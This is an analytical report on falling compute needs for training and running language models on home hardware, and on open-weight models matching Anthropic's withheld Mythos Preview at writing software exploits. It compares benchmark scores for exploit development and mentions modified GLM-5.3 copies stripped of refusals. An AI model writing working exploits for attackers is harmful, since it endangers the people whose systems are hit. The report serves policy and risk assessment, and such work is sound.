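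Someone who trains on a gaming PC has roughly the same amount of compute every year, so they miss the efficiency gains that depend on larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the difference using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for training runs that grew as they actually did, but only 155-fold for runs that stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At that fixed size, efficiency doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain also came from the switch to Transformers, which can't be repeated.

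However, a gaming PC is at less of a disadvantage than the factor of 20 suggests. It performs 10^16 FLOP in about five minutes and about 10^21 in a year. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves imply that a run of 10^21 FLOP gets roughly 40% of the saving available at 1.3 × 10^22, so a year-long run on a gaming PC is large enough to benefit from methods like the Transformer. The bigger problem is that past savings came largely from a single invention and from growing budgets, which gives little reason to expect a steady yearly saving on a fixed budget.

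These results are uncertain too. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the 2023 figure extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them. If the difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers is 25% smaller or larger than estimated, the total saving could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test the effect of changes in training data, or of anything invented after 2023. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, depends on scale as well, because a model that is too weak rarely succeeds, leaving little to reward.

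Results from released models seem to suggest the opposite. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. Training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but better methods mattered much more below it. The compute that major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected here for lucky guesses) fell 50-fold in about two years, to roughly 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A gaming PC would take two and a half years to do that much computation. With small developers included, the drop was close to 8,000-fold.

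The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the conflict. Gundlach and colleagues compared network designs by their loss on the same text. Mertens and colleagues compared test scores, which a developer can also raise by choosing better training data, copying a stronger model or preparing for the test. A score of 15% is low, and the result may not apply to abilities that only the largest models have.

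### Better data and larger teachers

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that what people call better algorithms is mostly better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a published collection of text, then trained models on different combinations. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year.

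A gaming PC could do one of these runs in three or four days, so this is some of the most direct evidence about small hardware. It is also one of the lowest estimates. But Patel and Han tested only public collections, most of them filtered in different ways from the same web scrapes. They left out text written by paid experts, text generated by other models, and all later training. They also note that filtering is limited by the finite stock of text it selects from, and may help large models less.

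Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress into five kinds:

- **Core learning methods**, such as the network design and the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and well-chosen settings for it, these have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 1.3 times a year.
- **Methods that let a model handle long texts.** Byrnes considers these important but does not know how to put a number on them.
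- **Optimisations for particular hardware.** They can make a crude first version perhaps 20 times faster, but they have a ceiling. A chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time, and a parameter cannot take up less than one bit.
- **Better data**, including answers from human experts and text that larger models produce.
- **Changes that add abilities rather than save compute**, such as training on human feedback, long reasoning and the use of tools.

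Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and most of these numbers are rough guesses. He checked them against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning methods, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from data. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100, an improvement of 1.9 times a year.

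The nanochat run took three hours on eight H100s, so a hobbyist with a gaming PC could finish it in about two weeks. In 2019, training a model with the same ability took one of the leading AI companies a week on 32 specialised chips. GPT-2 was a weak model, though, and its training compute was tiny by today's standards.

Other measurements of the same period show a faster rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

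Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" as DistilBERT did from BERT, makes the student seem to need less training compute than it does. Epoch AI points out that researchers usually count only the compute used to train the student. If the teacher took 10^26 FLOP and the student 10^23, a chart of the models trained with the least compute shows a 1,000-fold saving, but nobody could have produced the student with 10^23 FLOP alone. Byrnes thinks distillation is also the main reason models of a given quality have become cheaper to run.

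### From a data centre to a gaming PC

In Barnett's example, governments can no longer control AI by controlling compute once a single consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A simple calculation shows how soon that would happen at each of these rates.

Take a gaming PC that can perform 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a little less than the strongest ones, and assume that training uses 40% of that. In a year the PC performs

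8 × 10^13 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 10^21 FLOP.

The largest training runs have now exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If an ability takes that much computation to train, someone willing to wait a year would need hardware 10^5 times faster. If the computation required falls by a factor of r each year and the hardware stays the same, the gap closes after log(10^5) / log(r) years. An eight-chip server performs about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year at the same 40% utilization, so its initial gap is only a factor of 400.

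| Yearly saving | Where the rate comes from | Gaming PC | Eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han, public data and recipes in small runs | 26 years | 13 years |
| 1.9 times | Forethought, training runs held at 10^18 FLOP | 18 years | 9 years |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024), rounded | 10.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues (2025), central estimate | 6.4 years | 3.3 years |
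| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 5 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, upper figure | 2.8 years | 1.5 years |

The training run would then take another year. These dates are for matching a 2026 frontier model, which Barnett thinks is not yet catastrophically dangerous. If the first dangerous model takes 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP to train, each extra factor of ten delays the dates by 2.1 years at the threefold rate and about seven months at the 60-fold rate. Using ten PCs instead of one would bring the dates forward by the same amount, if their owner could connect them well enough.

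Every row of the table is calculated as if the saving will continue at the same rate until the gap has closed. There are good reasons to doubt that, so the outcome may depend on more than choosing the right rate.

The compute needed to train a given ability cannot keep falling exponentially forever. If it fell 60-fold every year for ten years, training a model to match a 2026 frontier model would take less than 2 × 10^8 FLOP, which is less than a model with 2 billion parameters needs to produce a single token. Nobody knows whether the fast rates will slow before or after the total saving reaches 10^5.

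The floor might matter early because memory is limited. In a year, a 32 GB card could train the largest model it can hold during training, with about 2 billion parameters, on some 80 billion tokens. Frontier developers use trillions. The extrapolation therefore holds only if a very small model can learn the same ability from a small fraction of the text. Language models may lose ability faster and faster as they shrink, as Stockfish lost strength on slower hardware. The steep decline could begin at a much larger size for language models, because they have to store far more knowledge than a chess engine does.

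**Savings that depend on scale.** If the next big invention resembles the Transformer, it will save much more in a run of 10^26 FLOP than in one of 10^21. Measurements at the frontier would then overstate the saving on the gaming PC. If later savings also depend on ever larger training runs, limits on those runs might slow the discovery of better methods too. Even the lower rows of the table aren't a safe lower bound on the saving for small machines, because they include the switch to Transformers or one-off improvements in filtering web text.

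**Dependence on larger teachers.** Some of the fastest reductions in training compute probably come from models that learned from larger ones, called teachers. A hobbyist can use this route only if someone else has already trained a model with the dangerous ability and lets others download or query it. If the teacher can be downloaded, someone who wants to do harm may not need to train anything, only to find hardware that can run it. If nobody has trained such a teacher, the hobbyist has to rely on slower kinds of progress.

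Secrecy could delay small trainers further. Among small models, Mertens and colleagues found that some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. A person at home has only published methods and data, so they may be years behind the best laboratory if the compute needed for a given ability falls at the slower rates. If it falls tenfold or more each year, they may be less than a year behind even if they could close only half of that gap.

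These estimates most strongly support the conclusion that training a model to a given ability takes less computing power every year, and that an eight-chip server can do it years before a gaming PC can. For the PC, a date within three years requires the highest published rate of improvement and no slowdown, while a date in the 2040s or later is possible even if progress continues.

### What AI-led research could do to the rate

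These rates come from a period when people did most of the research. AI systems now do a growing share of it, and if they speed up the search for better methods, those methods could in turn make the systems more productive researchers. It is unclear whether this loop could keep accelerating without more chips.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do and how much research AI produces per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if only the range of tasks grows, the same chips have to be spread over more work. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

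Efficiency progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each doubling of all the research done so far more than doubles the research output per unit of compute. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 doublings, barely above the threshold of one, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations, including none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The disagreement over past rates of progress is therefore also the largest source of doubt about whether progress will accelerate. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, and a shortage of compute for either could stop the feedback loop.

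Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback loop between AI capabilities and AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They calculate that, for it to do so, each one-point rise on Epoch's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain per point has been about 9%, but it has been rising.

Several bottlenecks could limit the effect. The savings depend on scale, which suggests that researchers may need ever larger training runs to make fast progress. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of automated researchers could be limited by how well they divide their work and recombine the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of data would slow an acceleration without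 stopping it. Automated researchers may even be particularly good at improving data. Patel and Han report a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that much past progress in data looks like something automated researchers could find by trial and error.

Ho expects the need for compute to slow software progress a lot. Still, if AI takes over AI research, he puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at something like 15%. That is the whole gap between the gaming PC and a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Not all of that progress would help the PC, because AIs doing research in a large data centre would probably look first for methods that work at that scale, and the company running them could keep those methods secret. But a company with plenty of these AIs and no way to get more chips would have a strong reason to search for methods that need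 less compute, and those methods would help small machines most.

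## Language models on gaming PCs, laptops and phones

Someone who downloads a trained model doesn't need the computing power to train it. They only need a machine with enough memory to hold the model and enough memory bandwidth to run it at a useful speed.

### What fits, and how fast it runs

A "dense" model uses every parameter for every token, so a graphics card has to read the whole model from memory for each token it produces. A dense model with 27 billion parameters at 4 bits (half a byte) each takes up 27 × 10^9 × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 GB. A card that reads 1,000 GB a second can therefore produce at most 1,000 / 13.5 = 74 tokens a second with it.

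Quantisation changes both the memory a model needs and its maximum speed. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model would fill 54 GB, too much for any gaming card, and the limit would be 18 tokens a second. At 2 bits, it would fill less than 7 GB and the limit would be about 150. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding, which makes the model less accurate. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts the usual loss at 4 bits at 1 to 3 points on an index where the best home models score in the forties. Real files also tend to be larger than multiplying parameters by bits would suggest. The 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, takes about 17 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*.

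Mixture-of-experts designs save bandwidth but not memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them per token, so it takes up 63 GB of memory while the chip reads only about 2.7 GB per token. It needs almost five times as much memory as the 27-billion-parameter model but a fifth of the bandwidth. The table gives the highest possible speeds for these two models and a small dense one, in tokens per second.

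| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | 4 billion, dense (2 GB) | 27 billion, dense (13.5 GB) | gpt-oss-120B (63 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | 895 | 133 | does not fit |
| Top MacBook Pro, 2026 | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 307 | 45 | about 220 |
| Ordinary laptop | 16–32 GB | 100 GB/s | 50 | 7 | does not fit |
| Phone | 8–12 GB | 50–80 GB/s | 25–40 | does not fit | does not fit |

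Actual speeds are usually lower than the limit set by memory bandwidth, especially for mixture-of-experts models. On a MacBook that reads 546 GB from memory a second, a dense 40 GB model runs at 8 to 12 tokens a second, close to its limit of 14. The mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-120B has a limit of about 200 there but runs at 40 to 60, probably because it reads so little data per token that other work takes up a larger share of the time.

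Some models can exceed the limit by guessing several tokens ahead and then checking all the guesses in a single read. Qwen 3.8 27B has this feature built in. In a test of machines under $6,000, reported in Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026), the fastest small desktop for one user cost about $4,000 and ran that model at 19.8 tokens a second, which is several times faster than most people read.

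If a model is too large for the graphics card, part of it can be stored in the computer's main memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes how the company Axel Labs ran a mixture-of-experts model with 748 billion parameters on a PC with one RTX 4090, the previous top gaming card. But even at 4 bits per parameter, such a model needs about 370 GB of memory, many times what a gaming PC usually has. Main memory is also far slower than the card's own, so the part of the model stored there tends to limit the speed.

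### How far home models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how long it took for the abilities of the best models to reach a single gaming card. They first worked out the largest model each card could hold at 4 bits, allowing about 9 GB for working memory and other overhead. The answer was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. On each of four measures, they then fitted one trend line to the best models under that size and another to the best models of any size, and took the average time between the two lines:

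- 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests
- 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro
- 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions
- 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74% in July 2025.

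Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* supports this with evidence from larger models. Across 17 tests, open-weight models trail by 4 to 6 months on the public ones but by 8 to 10 months on the private ones, which developers cannot train for. If tuning shortens the measured lag of home-sized models by a similar proportion, their true lag was between one and two years.

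Epoch had not updated the study by late November 2026, judging by its own list of research, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The laptop article gives a more recent picture, though it compares home models with each other and not with the frontier. It asks which open-weight model was the best that a 128 GB MacBook Pro could run at 5 tokens a second or more, using the Artificial Analysis index:

| Date | Model | Score |
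|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The laptop's memory stayed the same, and its bandwidth grew by only about half. Mixture-of-experts designs account for part of the gain. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, and a volunteer compressed it to 81 GB by storing most of them in about 2 bits each. The scores are for the full-precision versions, so the copy on the laptop does somewhat worse. Qwen3.6 27B, a dense model trained to reason at length, scored 46 and takes up 15 GB, so most of the two-year gain was also available on a gaming card.

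A score of 40 on the index does not mean twice the ability of a score of 20, so the laptop article overstates the rise when it describes it as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months.

### The lag for open models of any size

The best open-weight models trail closed models by less, but they are much too large for a home machine. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier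 with private models.

Other measures give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI found that, between January and May 2026, the lag on its own index of abilities averaged four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a lag of six to seven months for hacking.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, they would take up 1.4 TB, more than forty times the memory of the best gaming graphics card. Governments worried about who can run such a model have a few months before organisations with a server can, and longer before anyone with a gaming PC can run an equally capable one.

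### The falling cost of a given score

Prices are another way to measure how fast running costs fall. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues collected archived prices per token from April 2024 to October 2025. They multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model used on a test. This matters because reasoning models often have a low price per token but produce far more tokens. They then estimated how quickly the cost of achieving a given score fell, using only the models that offered the best score for their price.

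The cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between companies caused some of that fall. To exclude the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any company can offer them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left an improvement of about 3 times a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

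The rate at which costs fall varies a lot with the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The data on software engineering were too sparse to rule out no progress.

The cost of running a model can fall threefold without its memory needs falling as much. A mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation for each token, but the whole model still has to be held in memory. A company can spread the cost of that memory over many customers at once, while a person at home can't. For small machines, the more relevant trend is the fall in the number of parameters needed for a given ability. According to the "densing law", a pattern found in 51 open models, this number halves about every three and a half months, or falls roughly elevenfold a year.

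### Facts take up space

The densing law describes performance on tests that mostly measure skill. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that it does not hold for factual knowledge. A better method can help a model solve an equation with fewer parameters, but the model still has to store facts such as the year a museum opened. Experiments that Li cites found that language models can store about 2 to 3.6 bits of fact per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters can hold at most 7 to 12 GB of facts.

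Li asked models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well known to very obscure. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models showed no statistically significant improvement over older ones of the same size. Scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, while the densing law predicts 1.29. On GPQA Diamond, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month over a similar period.

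Mixture-of-experts designs do not get around this, because a model's total number of parameters predicts its factual score better than the number it uses per token. Very low-bit quantisation probably doesn't either. If each parameter holds 2 bits of fact, storing each one in fewer than 2 bits must erase some facts from a model that already holds as many as it can.

Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, a phone-sized model from August 2025, shows the split between skill and knowledge. It would take up about 2 GB. In Epoch's data it scores 61% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024. On MMLU-Pro, where reasoning helps less, it scores 52%, compared with 74% for GPT-4o.

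How much this limits a dangerous model depends on what the model needs to know. Li's questions test knowledge of bridges, sports clubs and little-known computer scientists, which is no use to an attacker. The facts needed for one kind of attack might fit in a small part of a small model, if somebody trained the model to hold them. A general-purpose model that has to handle whatever situation arises needs far more.

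### Replacing parameters with reasoning or documents

A smaller model can make up for its size by reasoning for longer when the answer is something it can work out. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning written by R1, DeepSeek's own much larger model. The retrained Qwen model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for Alibaba's standard version, but gained only 4 points on MMLU-Pro.

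Reasoning models can be slow on these machines. Epoch notes that they can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which takes four and a half minutes at 74 tokens a second, 17 minutes at the mini desktop's 19.8, and over an hour on a laptop that manages 5. An attacker may not mind waiting, unless the task requires acting faster than an opponent.

Reasoning helps much less with recalling facts. In 30 pairs of models with and without it, Li found an average gain of 2.3 points and none on the most obscure questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests this is because reasoning helps a model recall facts it has already stored. The largest models store 95–98% of the facts in the paper's test but fail to recall about 30% of them directly, and reasoning cuts that to 11–12%. Reasoning can't recover facts a model never stored. In Google's Gemma 3 family, these made up 85% of the test for a model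 with 1 billion parameters and 23% for one with 27 billion.

A searchable collection of documents seems the obvious remedy for a small model's limited knowledge, since disk space costs far less than fast memory. The compressed text of the English Wikipedia takes up about 25 GB, which fits on most phones. A fairly small collection may be enough. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reports that, in tests on models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, a collection with one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain. For the biggest model, that is about 12 GB of text.

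But a model must be able to use what it finds, and small ones are bad at this. According to *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters gained 8 points on questions it could not answer alone when it received search results. On questions it had been getting right, it lost 51 points, because the added text distracted it. It could already answer 18.5% of the questions, so the net effect was

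0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points.

Even when the search always supplied the right passage, the gain was only 4.2 points. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) reviews this research and notes that larger models may need such help less but use it better. Documents can therefore replace some of the parameters that hold facts, but the model still needs enough other parameters to read the documents well. A 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming card can probably use documents better than a 4-billion-parameter one on a phone, though these experiments did not test models as large as 27 billion parameters.

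### Long contexts and long tasks

The text a model is working on, called its context, also takes up memory. Most layers of the network save two lists of numbers for each token to avoid recomputing them for every later one. Epoch assumed 6.6 GiB (about 7 GB) for a context of 8,000 tokens and calculated that 20,000 tokens would take 15 GiB, half the memory of an RTX 5090. An agent that works through a large body of code can need a context of more than 100,000 tokens.

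The memory these lists take up has turned out to be easy to shrink, although it looked like a firm limit in 2025. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt has 74 billion parameters, uses 9 billion of them per token and saves the lists in only 8 of its 88 layers. In *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090*, Bartlett (2026) ran it on a gaming card from 2020 that sells second-hand for about $1,600. A context of 128,000 tokens took up 1 GiB, roughly a hundredth as much per token as Epoch had assumed. The model produced about 90 tokens a second, and 82 with the context mostly full.

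This did not make the model more capable. On Bartlett's own 47-item test, it got 22 right, the same as a Qwen model with half as many parameters.

Reliability on long tasks may be harder to preserve in a compressed model. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A small drop in accuracy, from a smaller model or coarser rounding, can therefore make success on a long task much less likely while barely changing a test score, unless the model notices and corrects its mistakes.

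There is little evidence on models small enough to run at home. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which rates models by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. Closed models can handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and open models reach the same level about four months later. But this comparison includes open models of any size, and the leading ones need a server.

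### Two forecasts for small machines

In mid-2026, Ahmad Osman, whose company sells systems for running AI locally, predicted that by late 2027 a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, then a leading open-weight model. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) calls this prediction conservative. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and the card can hold about 40 billion, so a model about a nineteenth of the size would have to be as capable. If the densing law continued to hold, that would take 15 months.

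The forecast is therefore plausible for skills such as coding and mathematics, but much less so for knowledge. By Li's measurements, a model with 40 billion parameters would score about 20 points lower on factual questions than one with 744 billion, regardless of when it was released. In a 2026 comparison, Qwen3.6 27B scored higher than an earlier Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on some coding tests, but the larger model still scored higher on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

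The other forecast, from the laptop article, is a score of about 75 on the same 128 GB laptop by May 2027. It only extends the two-year trend, and much of that trend came from mixture-of-experts designs and reasoning training, which home models have already adopted.

After the operating system's share of memory, a good phone has room for perhaps 10 billion parameters at 4 bits, a quarter of what the gaming card can hold. At the densing law's pace, the model size needed for a given capability would halve twice in about seven months, and a phone could then match what the card can run today. Memory bandwidth would still limit such a model to 10 to 16 tokens a second, so a 20,000-token answer would take 20 to 35 minutes. Osman says that an iPhone can already match GPT-4o, but does not name a model or a test.

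## Mythos and GLM-5.3: from a withheld ability to a free download

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with a similar ability. GLM-5.3 is too large for a gaming PC, but a single data-centre server can run it.

The withheld ability is writing exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw, for example to take control of a computer when its owner opens a web page. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* treats finding flaws and writing exploits as separate abilities, and an attacker needs both.

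### From April to August 2026

The model Anthropic withheld was Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested it on flaws in the Firefox browser that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model of February 2026, had found. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

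Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could fix their software first. It expected other AI developers to catch up. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) predicted that models at this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months.

The Chinese company Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June and announced its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At first only selected partners could use it. Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later, after safety tests with those partners (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The journalists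 Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's built-in refusals were online within days of the model's release.

Whether GLM-5.3 counts as a Mythos-level model depends on which test is used. If it does, it arrived about three months after Cheng and colleagues made their forecast, half the shortest time they predicted.

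### What the tests measured

Most comparisons use ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a version of V8 that still has it, along with the patch Chrome's developers later used to fix it. The model then has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. Software checks for 16 achievements, which range from reaching the faulty code to "arbitrary code execution", where the attacker can make V8 run any code they like.

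The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran this test on GLM-5.2 in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 completed 21.4% of the achievements and Mythos Preview 57.2%. On a measure that combined several tests, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got the same result on short hacking tasks, but in long simulated attacks on networks, GLM-5.2 only matched a Claude model from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

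In September, CAISI and Anthropic published test results for GLM-5.3 that seem to conflict. CAISI found it clearly weaker than the best American models, while Anthropic found it almost level with Mythos Preview. The table gives Vonk's figures for these two evaluations, along with CAISI's from July.

| ExploitBench evaluation | What the figure counts | Z.ai's model | American model |
|---|---|---|---|
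| CAISI, July | Share of the 16 achievements | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| CAISI, September | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | GLM-5.3: 61.1% | Best American score: 100% |
| Anthropic, September | Complete exploits, out of all attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) |

Much of the difference comes from the scoring. An exploit with 12 of the 16 achievements earns three quarters of the credit from CAISI and none from Anthropic. CAISI also keeps only the best of three attempts, while Anthropic counts every failure. Mythos Preview's own results show the effect. It scored 57% in CAISI's July test. In the tests that Cheng and colleagues describe, it achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws (51%), with up to six tries at each. But only 14% of its single attempts in September produced a complete exploit.

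The evaluators also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, its own model from April, while CAISI used the best American models available in September. CAISI's combined measure put GLM-5.3 about four months behind those American models. Mythos Preview was only a few weeks old four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so the two evaluations roughly agree about how capable GLM-5.3 was.

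Anthropic's result does not show which of the two models is better, because two equally able models would differ by six or more successes in 410 attempts about half the time. As Vonk points out, Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, because GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to models whose weights Anthropic keeps private. But CAISI, which has no such interest, also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

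### Evidence for a wider gap

GLM-5.3 does worse on ExploitGym, a broader test with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other open-source software. It scored 9.4% in CAISI's evaluation, compared with 44.4% for the best American model. In May, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the tasks, or 17%, with two hours for each. If the settings were comparable, GLM-5.3's success rate was about half that of Mythos Preview, the model it supposedly matched.

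GLM-5.3 is also unreliable in longer attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

Kimi K3, another open-weight model, shows that general progress does not automatically bring this ability. Moonshot released it in July, more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. With partial credit for incomplete exploits, Kimi K3 still scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

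Kimi K3 did better at attacking a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

Within weeks, Z.ai had a model that could write complete exploits, apparently without training a new one from scratch. Z.ai reports that its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% with GLM-5.2 to 54.4% with GLM-5.3 (KrASIA, *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*). It attributes every gain to further training of the same base model (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to write exploits had more than doubled (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 2026). How soon a dangerous ability becomes public may therefore depend on whether any one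 capable developer trains for it and publishes the model.

### Using a known flaw and finding a new one

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both give the model a known flaw, which removes much of the work of a real attack and lets weaker models do the early steps. Cheng and colleagues report that every model they compared could reach or trigger the flaws in V8, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards an exploit. Only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the "sandbox", a barrier that keeps a flaw in V8 from giving access to the rest of the browser.

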